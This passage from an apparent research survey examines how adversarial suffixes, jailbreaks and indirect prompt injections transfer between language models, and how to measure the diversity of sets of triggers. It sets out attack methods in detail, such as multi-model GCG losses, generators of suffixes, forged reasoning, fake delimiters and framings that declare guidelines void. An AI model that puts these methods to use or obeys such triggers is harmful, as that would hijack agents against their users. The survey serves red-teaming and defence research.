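These models are now old, but Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, still describe GCG-style attacks as transferring poorly. Their remedy follows from the argument about shared weaknesses. They pooled 1,686 suffixes found on models from three families and trained a small generator to produce more like them. Suffixes that exploit one model's quirks should make up a smaller part of such a pool. The generated suffixes broke 99% of test requests on GPT-3.5-Turbo. On GPT-4o they broke 45%, more than twice as many as the best competing method.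 A request counted as broken if any of the sampled suffixes worked, so these figures describe sets of suffixes. Rajput and Subramanyam did not vary the mix of source models, so it is unclear how much of the transfer came from pooling.

### Final loss and universality

If a search picks up quirks late, a suffix that scores poorly on its own objective might work more widely than one that scores well. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested 15 GCG suffixes, each on 29 harmful requests it had not been optimised for. Suffixes with a poor final loss (at least 1.5) worked 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss. They suggest that further optimisation fits a suffix to its original request.

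Every test ran on Mistral-7B, so the result concerns universality across requests rather than transfer between models. It also rests on very few suffixes, as the 51.3% success rate over all 15 implies that the high-loss group contained only three. One of those worked on 27 of the 29 requests, and the other two averaged about 60%. The suffixes came from searches on five different models, so their losses may not be comparable.

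A second experiment suggests the opposite. Wertheizer and colleagues stopped GCG after different numbers of steps and tried the suffixes on eight new requests. On Mistral-7B, the success rate was 30.0% after 10 steps and 36.2% after 500, while the average loss fell from 2.94 to 1.06. More optimisation therefore did not reduce universality and may have increased it slightly. Most of the success came within the first ten steps, which is a more robust finding than the slight increase, although Mistral-7B might have answered some of those requests without any suffix. On Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, suffixes worked on fewer than 1% of new requests.

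### Similar representations

Each layer of a language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called representations. If two models represent text similarly, a text that misleads one might also mislead the other. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this idea in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using all 380 ordered pairs of 20 open-weight models.

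To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the 100 others whose representations lay nearest to it, which produced a million links per model. The similarity of two models is the number of links they have in common divided by the number found in at least one of them:

similarity = |*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂| / |*G*₁ ∪ *G*₂|

Two models that agreed on 400,000 links would score 400,000 / 1,600,000 = 0.25. The prompts were harmless, so the measure does not depend on how the models refuse.

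The researchers then applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers to each resulting prompt from every model. They defined a jailbreak's strength as the average harmfulness of the ten answers, and counted it as successful on a target if at least one answer passed a threshold. Strength on one model predicted success on another, and did so better when the models were more similar. It was never a poor predictor for highly similar pairs, but it also worked well for some dissimilar ones.

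This is evidence against the simplest version of the trade-off, in which more effective attacks transfer worse. It is compatible with the version above, in which strength comes partly from *c*. The jailbreaks came from a fixed collection rather than a search on each source model, so they were not fitted to that model's quirks. The measure also concerns how the jailbreaks rank, so strength on the source could perfectly predict which ones work on a target even if only a handful do.

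Angell and colleagues next tried to make models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless requests only. In the clearest case, this raised the similarity between the representations of Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it imitated, and so did GCG suffixes optimised on the imitator. An attacker could therefore prepare a better source model using only harmless queries to the target. The experiment shows that imitation increases transfer, but it is less clear that similar representations are the reason, because similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer did not follow the same pattern.

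Wertheizer and colleagues tried the opposite. If similar representations cause transfer, pushing them apart should block it. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models relate the prompts in a set to one another:

CKA = tr(*K*₁*K*₂) / √( tr(*K*₁*K*₁) · tr(*K*₂*K*₂) )

Each *K* is a table of the similarities between every pair of prompts in one model, adjusted for the average. A CKA of 1 means the two models arrange the prompts in the same way. The researchers trained a small add-on that lowered the defended model's CKA with a second, fixed model on 30 harmful prompts. The training also pushed the model towards refusing harmful requests and kept its ordinary answers intact. They then ran 2,000 GCG attacks generated on 20 models. Success on Mistral-7B fell from about 36% to 1.1%, although the training had included no attacks.

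The controls weaken this apparent support for the shared-weakness account. When the researchers removed the CKA term and kept the rest, transferred attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time. The CKA on harmful prompts was then 0.58, about twice the 0.28 of the full method, so blocking transfer did not require pushing the models that far apart. Without the CKA term, the model's refusal rate on harmless requests in an over-refusal test rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 points for the full method. The term therefore helped keep the model usable but was not needed to stop the attacks. Pushing a model away from its own original version also reduced attack success. This would move it away from similar models too, so the result does not refute the account, but it means the defence can work without a second model to move away from.

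The paper's results for undefended models are also mixed. Within families of related models, the correlation between CKA and transfer was 0.78, or 0.91 when the researchers left out one model that resisted its relatives' suffixes. Across families it was −0.34. In the full set of results, the target model often mattered far more than the source. NeuralChat gave harmful answers in 60–82% of cases whichever model the suffixes came from, which suggests that it might have answered many of the requests without them. Llama-3 and Phi-2 did so in at most 1% of cases, so similarity to the source model can explain little about how these three targets responded.

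So the evidence for shared representations is strongest within families, where Hofer and colleagues also found that injection triggers kept much of their effect. But related models also share training data and design, and these experiments do not separate the causes. Even with the defence, GCG succeeded 40% of the time when the researchers ran it directly on Mistral-7B. TAP, a method in which a language model writes and revises jailbreaks in ordinary prose, succeeded 58% of the time both before and after the defence. The attacks that succeeded after the training therefore did not depend on what it removed.

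### Attention just before the answer

Another explanation concerns where a suffix acts. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the representation of a later one. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* traces the effect of GCG suffixes to the few fixed tokens that chat software adds after a user's message to mark the start of the model's turn.

Across 1,000 successful jailbreaks on Gemma2-2B, blocking attention from the fixed tokens to the suffix made nearly every attack fail. Blocking attention between the suffix and other parts of the text had much less effect. A second test used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failure and one success on the same request. Copying the attention output at the fixed tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made the failed attack work in most pairs.

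They then measured how far a suffix dominates this point. Let *Y* be everything that attention contributes to the last fixed token at a given layer, and *Y*ₛ the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's share is

*D* = ⟨*Y*ₛ, *Y*⟩ / ‖*Y*‖²

and the shares of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes had shares more than 1.5 times those of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the influence of the harmful request itself almost disappeared from the early layers onwards. Suffixes with larger shares tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layer. The pattern held even among attacks that the model refused, so a large share is not just a by-product of success.

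Interventions in both directions support the account. When the researchers changed GCG to reward attention to the suffix, the average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B, with a smaller gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B. When they weakened the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to the fixed tokens, the success rate on a set of difficult attacks fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. Starting GCG from a handwritten jailbreak, with no change to the loss, mostly helped about as much as rewarding attention. This may be related to the better transfer of the handwritten start in Neural Exec, although the gains here were in universality, not transfer.

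Every chat model needs some way to mark the start of its turn, so dominance at that point could be a weakness that many models share. The study measures success across requests on the same model, so it doesn't test this. The account may also fit injection less well, because a jailbreak suffix sits immediately before the fixed tokens, while a trigger planted in a web page may be followed by the rest of the page.

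### Cues about who is speaking

Role confusion applies directly to injection. Ye and colleagues tested four models from three developers and found that they infer who is speaking more from style than from role tags. They took 200 real conversations and put the users' words inside tool-output tags, as happens when a web page imitates a user. On every model, their classifier gave those words a 76–88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

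This makes style a good candidate for a weakness that models share. Developers choose their own tags, but people write to all chatbots in much the same way, so a trigger that sounds like a user doesn't need model-specific tokens. Even a plain statement that the text came from the user can work. Ye and colleagues put the same malicious command into 212 templates and ranked them by how strongly the command registered as user text. Templates of this kind made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5%.

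If role confusion is the right explanation, forged reasoning should transfer less well than an imitation of a user, because models differ in how their reasoning sounds. The plausibility of the forged reasoning seems to matter little, since forgeries with absurd justifications succeeded about as often as those with plausible ones (60% against 63%). But Ye and colleagues wrote their forgeries in the style of each target, and did not test how well one unchanged trigger works on several models.

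### Attacks written by people

The largest test of transfer for injections is a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

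The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Transfer depended heavily on which model an attack had already broken.

| Model already broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (source) | 44–81% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | above 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

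Many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model they had broken. On the Claude and GPT models, for instance, 50% or somewhat more succeeded again. A transfer rate of 44–81% is therefore high, and some of the failures to transfer are probably due to chance.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that attacks differ mainly in strength and models mainly in resistance, so an attack that beats the most resistant model usually beats the others. Under either explanation, attacks that work on a resistant model also tend to work on other models, as the injections that hijacked GPT-5 did in the TRAP benchmark. Success on an easily attacked model is a much poorer guide to how the attack will do elsewhere.

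The figures probably overstate transfer from the robust models. Participants could switch freely between models, so someone may have developed an attack on several weaker models before it broke Claude Opus 4.5. The rerun included only 44 attacks that had broken that model, and a few skilled people produced a large share of all successes. The models date from late 2025, but the organisers ran further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

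The techniques that worked fit the role-confusion account fairly well. The organisers sorted the attempts into 27 techniques, and forged reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. In the rerun, however, it succeeded 27% of the time, slightly less often than fake user and assistant messages and fake delimiters, which succeeded around 30% of the time. Role confusion would predict this order, and Dziemian and colleagues also suggest that different reasoning formats may be responsible. The gap is small, though, and most of the attacks in the rerun came from the less robust models. The ranking also varied by model family, with fake delimiters among the most successful techniques against the GPT and Claude models and other techniques ranking higher against the open-weight models.

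The organisers also looked for attacks that worked widely with only small changes of wording. They grouped successful attacks with very similar text and found five groups that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Together these attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models, though no single attack necessarily worked on all nine. In each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios, one participant wrote all the attacks. This suggests that broad templates were hard to find, or at least that few people looked for them.

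Those four groups used different framings: the simulation, formal documents that declared the usual guidelines void, eye-catching lists of high-priority rules, and invented ethical settings for the model. A comparison of wording would count them as diverse, but all four introduce new rules and present them as having authority over the old ones, so they may exploit the same weakness.

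## Search methods that aim for transfer

Scoring each candidate trigger on several models is the most direct way to favour weaknesses that the models share. Other methods use a single source model and change the training prompts, the score, the form of the trigger or the search algorithm. Some of these aim for triggers that work across many prompts, so their results are only indirect evidence about transfer between models.

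### Searching on several models

A search on several models minimises the sum of their losses:

*L*(*t*) = Σₘ −log *p*ₘ(*y* | *x*, *t*)

Here *t* is the trigger, *x* is the rest of the input, and *p*ₘ is the probability that model *m* assigns to the attacker's chosen output *y*. Suppose that trigger A gives the output a probability of 90% on one model and 1% on another, while trigger B gives it 40% on both. A has the higher average probability (45.5% against 40%), but its loss is 4.7 and B's is 1.8, so the search keeps B. Because the logarithm falls steeply as a probability approaches zero, failure on any one model adds a lot to the loss, and minimising the sum therefore favours triggers that work on every model in it.

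GCG, the standard gradient search, is awkward to run on several models together if they have different tokenisers, the components that split text into tokens. At each position in the trigger, the gradient contains one slope for every token in the model's vocabulary. Two models with different vocabularies produce lists of different lengths, whose entries refer to different pieces of text. The positions may not match either, because a string that is four tokens long for one model may be six for another, so GCG cannot simply add the gradients together. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem when they ran GCG on Vicuna and Guanaco, because both models derive from Meta's Llama and share its tokeniser. But models with the same tokeniser are often closely related, and a search on them may favour weaknesses specific to that family.

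A search could avoid this by using a single model's gradient to propose swaps, turning each candidate into text, then tokenising that text separately for every model and computing each model's loss. The proposals would suit one model better than the others, but this may not matter much, since random proposals did no worse than gradient-based ones in the agent tests described earlier.

Tokenisers cause trouble even when a search uses only one model. Hofer (2025), in *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents*, the master's thesis that preceded those agent tests, points out that a search works with tokens while an attacker has to plant text. The model's tokeniser may split that text at different points, so the model receives a different sequence from the one that scored well. Hofer's program converts each candidate to text and back, and discards it if the tokens change. A search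 that used several models would have to make this check for each of them. Hofer also restricted triggers to ordinary printable characters, partly because tokenisers treat these more consistently. The triggers still almost never worked on GPT-5, but each search used only one source model, so this result does not test summed losses.

### Searching on many prompts

Averaging over prompts is easier, because every loss comes from the same model, but it is slow, because the program must run each candidate on each prompt. In *Efficient Universal Goal Hijacking with Semantics-guided Prompt Organization*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for a suffix that makes a model give one fixed response, such as a fake security warning, whatever the user has asked. To save time, their search starts with a single prompt and adds the next one when the suffix works on at least 80% of the current set,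 up to a total of 50.

The search chooses and orders its prompts by meaning. From a pool of 1,000, it first takes the two prompts whose representations in the model are least alike. It then repeatedly adds the prompt that is least similar, on average, to those it already has, until it has 50. It sorts these by their similarity to the target response and starts with the most similar, which is presumably the easiest to redirect. In a test on one target response, this order led to faster progress than any of ten random orders.

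On Llama-2-7B, the suffixes produced the exact response for 93.4% of 1,000 new prompts, averaged over ten target responses. The earlier method of Liu and colleagues, which uses all the prompts from the start, reached 54.3%. Huang and colleagues stopped every search after about a day on one high-end GPU. The earlier method ran to that limit every time and had no success on three of the ten responses, so its lower score may reflect the time limit. Most of the improvement came from the growing set of prompts, which reached 85.5% without selecting or ordering them.

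The choice of prompts mattered mainly when the prompts were nearly identical. With 50 near-copies of one question about staying healthy, the suffix worked on only 5% of new prompts. Five random selections from the pool averaged 84.3%, and the deliberately varied selection reached 92.6%. The best random selection reached 90.1%, and all these figures come from one target response, so a random sample of ordinary prompts may be nearly as good as a deliberately varied one.

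The training prompts are diverse, but each search returns only one suffix, tied to one response. Huang and colleagues say they do not address universality across models. They ran separate searches on Vicuna, Mistral and Guanaco, with success rates of 81–85%.

Liang, Li and Yu (2024), in *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, varied the payloads as well as the prompts and tested transfer. As in Neural Exec, the trigger surrounds the payload, which here is the text the model should output. They took 5,000 training examples from public collections of instructions and inserted the attack at a random point in the user's input. The payloads included wrong answers, irrelevant answers in the right format, and answers taken from other conversations. The search kept a queue of good triggers and developed them in parallel to avoid getting stuck on one.

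The triggers made the source models, Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, output exactly the payload 67.8% and 54.1% of the time, respectively. A plain handwritten instruction did so about 12% of the time on each. On eight other models from the same two families, the triggers' exact success rate ranged from 12.9% to 48.8%, compared with 5.9–13.0% for the handwritten instruction. Success depended heavily on model size and version. The Qwen trigger worked 48.8% of the time on the newer Qwen-2.5-7B but only 12.9% on Qwen-2-72B, a larger model of the same generation as the source.

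Part of the apparent loss in transfer comes from the scoring. On Llama-3.1-70B, the exact success rate was 22.4%, but it rises to 56.7% if outputs that reproduce the payload and then continue are also counted. The optimised trigger's advantage over the handwritten instruction also depended on the payload's format. When the payload was structured data, the trigger did no better on three of the four held-out Llama models.

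Liang and colleagues did not test any model outside the source model's family, and they suggest training on several models together as future work. They also reported only the best trigger from each search and did not compare the triggers in the queue, which might have been varied.

Hofer's results suggest that averaging over tasks may not produce triggers that work on new kinds of task. His gradient search averaged over 18 cases involving email, banking and workplace chat. Its triggers succeeded 25.7% of the time on combinations of tasks from the training set and 10.6% on travel bookings, which were absent from the training set. The success rate of triggers written by a language model fell less, from 28.2% to 21.4%. The two averages cover different pairs of target models, so their starting levels are not comparable, but the smaller fall suggests that triggers in ordinary language depend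 less on the tasks used to find them.

### Scoring triggers by a model's activations

GCG scores a trigger by the probability of a particular output. A different score might capture a more general effect of successful attacks on a model. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) based their score on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt.

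They began with attacks that people had written for Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to override one another's instructions. They cut the attacks into openings, middles and endings, and recombined these into thousands of templates. They ran 20,000 prompts on a source model, usually Qwen2.5-7B, and recorded the activations and whether each attack succeeded. Finally, they trained a small classifier to predict success from the activations.

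The classifier gives each prompt *x* one score for failure, *f*₀, and one for success, *f*₁. Li and colleagues combine them into an energy:

*E*(*x*) = −log( exp(*f*₀(*x*)) + exp(*f*₁(*x*)) )

The term comes from physics, where a system is more likely to be in a low-energy state. Here, a low-energy prompt is meant to be a strong attack.

The search starts from one of the recombined human attacks and repeatedly picks a random token. BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, proposes a replacement that fits the context. The program then accepts the change with probability

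min( 1, [ exp(−*E*(new)) · *q*(old) ] / [ exp(−*E*(old)) · *q*(new) ] )

where *q* is the probability BERT gives to the old or new token in that position. Suppose that a change lowers the energy by 0.5 and that BERT considers the new token twice as likely as the old one. The ratio is *e*^0.5 × ½ ≈ 0.82, so the program accepts the change 82% of the time. Dividing by *q*(new) corrects for BERT's habit of proposing common words more often. If both tokens were equally likely and the energy rose by 0.5, the program would still accept the change 61% of the time.

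This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore possibilities through random steps and visit the better ones more often. Because it sometimes accepts a worse prompt, it can escape dead ends that would trap a search that accepts only improvements. It returns the lowest-energy prompt it found. It needs the source model's activations but not its gradients, and it never queries the target model.

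The energy has a weakness as a measure of attack strength because its formula does not distinguish a confident prediction of success from a confident prediction of failure. Scores of *f*₀ = 0 and *f*₁ = 3 give the same energy as *f*₀ = 3 and *f*₁ = 0. Any link between energy and attack success therefore has to be shown with data. When Li and colleagues grouped the starting prompts by success rate, the groups with lower energy had higher success, with a correlation of −0.98.

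The reported average success rate of 49.6% on five models includes the source model. The table shows the source model separately from the other four and adds the same figures for the unoptimised starting prompts.

| Prompts | Qwen2.5-7B (source) | Mean of four held-out models |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 58.7% | 8.4% |
| Starting prompts | 58.0% | 41.3% |
| After activation-guided search | 71.6% | 44.1% |

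The search improved results by 13.6 points on the source model and 2.8 points on the held-out models. The smaller gain could be chance, with about 250 prompts per model. On GPT-4o-mini, the only closed model, success was 23.2% both before and after the search. Nearly all the transfer on these tasks therefore came from the text the game's players had written. The handwritten starting point in Neural Exec seemed to help transfer in a similar way.

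The search helped more on two tasks that were not used to train the classifier. The success rate across the five models rose from 20.7% with the starting prompts to 36.6%, and the gain was just as large on the four held-out models. Two tasks are a very small sample, but the result suggests that the activations contain some general information about what makes an attack work.

Li and colleagues describe their prompts as diverse but do not measure diversity. The search proposes as many changes as the prompt has tokens, so the result probably stays fairly close to the starting text. Any variety in technique would then come mostly from the players' attacks.

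### Sampling from a distribution of suffixes

The methods so far improve one string at a time. Rajput and Subramanyam's SALSA instead learns from successful GCG suffixes to generate new ones on demand. It also avoids having to combine gradients from models with different tokenisers, because the GCG searches ran separately on each source model and only the resulting suffixes were pooled.

The generator is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns a suffix *s* into a range of likely codes *z*, each a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the suffix from a code. Training maximises

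E[ log *p*(*s* | *z*) ] − KL( *q*(*z* | *s*) ‖ *p*(*z*) )

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the encoder when the distribution of its codes, *q*(*z* | *s*), moves away from a standard normal distribution, *p*(*z*). After training, the program can draw a random code from *p*(*z*) and decode it into a new suffix. Preparing 100 suffixes for a request takes 0.04 seconds, while a GCG search takes about six minutes.

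Rajput and Subramanyam also prove that the average success rates of the generated and original suffixes differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the generator shifts 10% of the probability from some suffixes to others, the averages differ by at most 10 percentage points. They did not measure this distance, so the proof shows why the approach could work but does not guarantee a particular success rate.

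With 100 suffixes per request, the attack succeeded on 96% of requests on Llama-2-13B, which was not a source model, and on all requests on five other open-weight models, including the more recent OLMo-3.1-32B. The individual suffixes were weak, however:

| Suffixes tried per request | Success on Llama-2-13B | Expected from independent attempts at 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
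| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The close match suggests the set contains many suffixes that each work on a few requests. Rajput and Subramanyam reasonably take the rise as evidence that the generator has not collapsed into repeating a few reliable suffixes. But the question about sets requires each trigger to reach the success threshold τ on its own, and this set would qualify only for a τ of around 5%.

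Two comparisons on GPT-4o help explain the transfer. A competing generator succeeded on 1% of requests when its training suffixes came from Llama-2 alone and on 22% when they also came from Vicuna and Guanaco, which supports pooling suffixes across source models. Suffixes drawn directly from SALSA's training set succeeded on 32% of requests, compared with 45% for those its generator produced. The margins of error overlap, so the generator may have added little beyond speed. SALSA's training set was also uneven, with three quarters of its suffixes from one small Gemma model.

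The samples appear to differ only in their tokens. All the examples that Rajput and Subramanyam print are jumbles of word fragments, typesetting commands and pieces of code. The two researchers call this diversity, but they did not measure how much the samples vary in wording or technique. The training suffixes come from *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, which found that GCG suffixes work through one mechanism, by dominating the model's attention just before it answers. A generator that imitates those suffixes probably produces different wordings that work through the same mechanism.

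### Requiring fluent text

Another approach is to make the search return something closer to ordinary language. An early example is Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*. They attacked text classifiers built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so their triggers carry no payload and success means changing a correct classification to a wrong one. Their loss has two parts:

*L* = *L*(attack) + *α* · *L*(fluency)

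The fluency loss is the negative of the average probability that the model assigns to each trigger token after the first, given the tokens before it. A larger *α* gives fluency more weight in the search. With the best choice of *α*, the triggers changed more than 70% of correct classifications on each of six datasets. The triggers look like scraps of headlines and website menus, and Xu and Wang acknowledge that people still find them unnatural.

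They then tried the triggers on classifiers built on BERT. Choosing the best *α* for each dataset after seeing these results would make fluency look better than it is, because it would use the held-out model to select the trigger. The average over all six datasets and all five non-zero values of *α* is a fairer comparison:

| Trigger length | Success on BERT without the fluency term | With the fluency term |
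|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 61% | 41% |
| 5 tokens | 45% | 49% |
| 7 tokens | 49% | 55% |

Fluency made short triggers transfer much worse and longer ones slightly better. A three-token trigger may be too short to be both fluent and effective. The gains for longer triggers are small and vary between datasets, and BERT and RoBERTa are closely related, so this is weak evidence that fluency itself improves transfer.

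Li and colleagues' readable prompts transferred far better than GCG's strings, but the prompts their search started from were already readable and transferred almost as well unchanged. People had written those starting prompts to override instructions, so their content may explain the transfer as well as their fluency does.

Fluency must reduce the number of possible wordings. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is as a number of equally likely choices per token, and found about 128 for their prompts and 17,464 for GCG's. With 128 choices per token, 20 tokens still allow roughly 10⁴² strings, so a tester would not run out of wordings. Fluency could even widen the range of techniques, because an argument or a false claim of authority needs intelligible language. Neither study tested this.

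### Redesigning the search algorithm

*Claudini* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents design the search algorithms, whereas people designed each of those above. An agent reads existing algorithms and their results, writes a new version, tests it with a fixed amount of computation, and uses the result to plan the next. The agents mostly combined and tuned known methods.

In the experiment most relevant to injection, the agents developed their algorithms on three small models, using the artificial task of making a model output ten random tokens. The researchers then tested the best algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection that had not been used in development. An attack succeeded if the model output one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. An agent-designed algorithm succeeded on 100% of the 50 test instructions, while the best existing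 algorithm succeeded on 82% after automated tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the best agent-designed algorithm reached 92%.

The algorithm carried over to Meta-SecAlign, but it still optimised the trigger on that model, with full access to its gradients. The 100% result therefore measures effectiveness as defined here. *Claudini* reports no test of an unchanged trigger on a second model and no measure of diversity in its main results.

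Search algorithms can overfit, as triggers can. One agent found a shortcut that gave very low losses on the development task, but the resulting algorithm did worse on Meta-SecAlign than tuned versions of existing algorithms. Agents optimize the score they are given, which here was the loss on the model under attack. A natural next experiment would be to score algorithms by how well their triggers work on other models, or by how much the triggers differ.

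### Properties measured in each study

The success rates below cannot be compared between rows because the studies used different tasks and definitions of success. Some studies measured related qualities, such as the variety of the training prompts or the fluency of the triggers, but none measured how much the triggers in a set differ from one another. So none can show whether a set is effective, transferable and diverse at once.

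| Study | Effectiveness (source model) | Transfer (held-out models) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 81–93% | not measured | not measured |
| Liang and colleagues | 54–68% | 13–49%, within the same family | not measured |
| Hofer, gradient search on 18 cases | 25% on Qwen3-4B | below 2% on GPT-5 | not measured |
| Li and colleagues | 72% | 44% | not measured |
| Rajput and Subramanyam | not measured | 45–100%, with 100 suffixes per request | inferred, not measured |
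| Xu and Wang | above 70% with the best *α* | 30–69% on BERT | not measured |
| *Claudini*, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 100% | not measured for triggers | not measured |

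## Measuring how diverse a set of triggers is

Two triggers can share almost no tokens and still use the same technique, as Neural Exec's optimised triggers seem to do. Anyone measuring diversity therefore has to decide which differences to count. The simplest measures compare wording, others compare meaning, and the most recent compare technique.

### Shared words

If *A* and *B* are the sets of tokens in two triggers, then

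wording distance = 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Two triggers with 20 different tokens each, four of them in common, are 1 − 4/36 = 0.89 apart. This ignores the order of the tokens. BLEU, a score from machine translation, takes some account of order by comparing runs of consecutive words:

BLEU = *b* · exp( (1/*N*) Σₙ log *p*ₙ )

Here *p*ₙ is the share of *n*-word runs in one text that also occur in the other, *N* is the length of the longest run considered, and *b* is a penalty for short texts. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score between texts in the same set. Subtracting it from 1 gives a measure of diversity.

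Rewording a text raises both measures even if nothing else changes. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compare two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set describes different situations and the other mostly rephrases the same one, yet the rephrased set scored higher on self-BLEU diversity (0.593 against 0.486). They tested 12 diversity measures and found that those based on wording were reliable for well-formed sentences but also gave high scores to nonsense and shuffled words. Strings from gradient search look more like the nonsense, so these measures will rate almost any set of them as diverse. A trained attacker can also raise its score with trivial edits.

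### Distance between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. If *x*ᵢ is the vector for trigger *i*, scaled to length 1, the mean cosine distance of a set of *n* triggers is

*d̄* = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) · Σᵢ₍ᵢ﹤ⱼ₎ (1 − *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ)

This is 0 for identical triggers and close to 1 for unrelated ones. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) compared the two kinds of measure on sets of sentences that people had deliberately worded in varied ways. Some sets also varied in content, while others did not. Measures based on word runs gave nearly the maximum score to both types of set. Embeddings separated them better, though not as well as human judges did.

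Embeddings are a flawed measure of trigger diversity because they represent everything in the text, including the payload. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, measured this with jailbreak prompts for 50 harmful requests. Prompts that shared both a request and a technique had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the technique lowered it only to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. A second embedding model and a second list of techniques gave the same pattern. Judged by embedding similarity, a set that repeats one technique with many payloads will therefore look diverse, and a set that delivers one payload in many ways will look repetitive.

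Researchers have dealt with this in several ways. When they evaluated AUTOPI, Damianakis and Psounis replaced the attacker's goal, and any names or addresses in it, with placeholders before embedding the text. Song and colleagues remove the information that identifies the request from the vectors themselves. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compares only attacks that make the same request, and measures how much of its original variety an attacker keeps during training:

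retention = Σ_*b* *d*_*b*(trained) / Σ_*b* *d*_*b*(untrained)

where *d*_*b* is the mean cosine distance between attacks for request *b*. A retention of 0.75 means that the attacker has lost a quarter of its variety. Tava also makes the comparison among attacks of similar length, in case a change in length explains the result.

A diversity score can depend a lot on what is compared. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel et al., 2024) reports a diversity of 0.21 for one trained attacker's prompt injections as a whole, but 0.56 for their style.

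Even without payloads, embeddings capture technique only partly. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, removed the payloads from 4,663 attack templates, sorted them into 33 clusters by their embeddings, and compared the clusters with technique labels. Agreement was 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. It rose to 0.51 when they instructed the embedding model to represent how a prompt was built instead of what it asked for. But templates from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques shared a cluster in only 0.3% of pairs, compared with 15% of random pairs, so each benchmark's wording still had a strong effect.

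### The Vendi score

The average distance between triggers can hide duplicates. Suppose one set consists of 50 copies each of two unrelated triggers, and another consists of 100 different triggers, each with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to all the others. The mean cosine distances are almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.50, although the first set contains only two distinct triggers.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, tells these sets apart. It starts from a table *K* of the similarities between all pairs of triggers. After dividing the table by *n*, one calculates its eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1 and show how the set's variety is spread over independent directions. The score is

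*V* = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The score estimates how many different triggers a set effectively contains, from 1 if all are identical to *n* if no two have anything in common. Two triggers with a similarity of 0.6 give eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.2, and a score of 1.65. The two sets above score 2 and about 19.

How well the score measures diversity depends on the similarities in the table. Friedman and Dieng consider the free choice of similarity function a strength because it lets users decide which kind of diversity to measure. But with ordinary embeddings, the score has the same problem with payloads as the mean distance.

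The Vendi score also tends to rise with the size of the set. Ospanov and Farnia (2024) tested this on collections of images in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* With cosine similarity, the score had nearly levelled off by 5,000 images, but with another common similarity function it was still growing at 20,000. Sets of successful attacks often number in the hundreds or fewer, so comparing scores between sets of different sizes is unsafe.

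None of these summaries shows whether every pair of triggers is at least δ apart, as the question at the start requires. That depends on the smallest distance in the set. The set with 50 copies of each trigger has a mean distance of 0.51, but it fails for any δ above zero because its smallest distance is zero.

### Counting techniques

Technique coverage ignores wording altogether. If *T*ᵢ is the set of techniques in successful attack *i*, and the list contains *N* techniques, then

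coverage = |*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂ ∪ … ∪ *T*ₙ| / *N*
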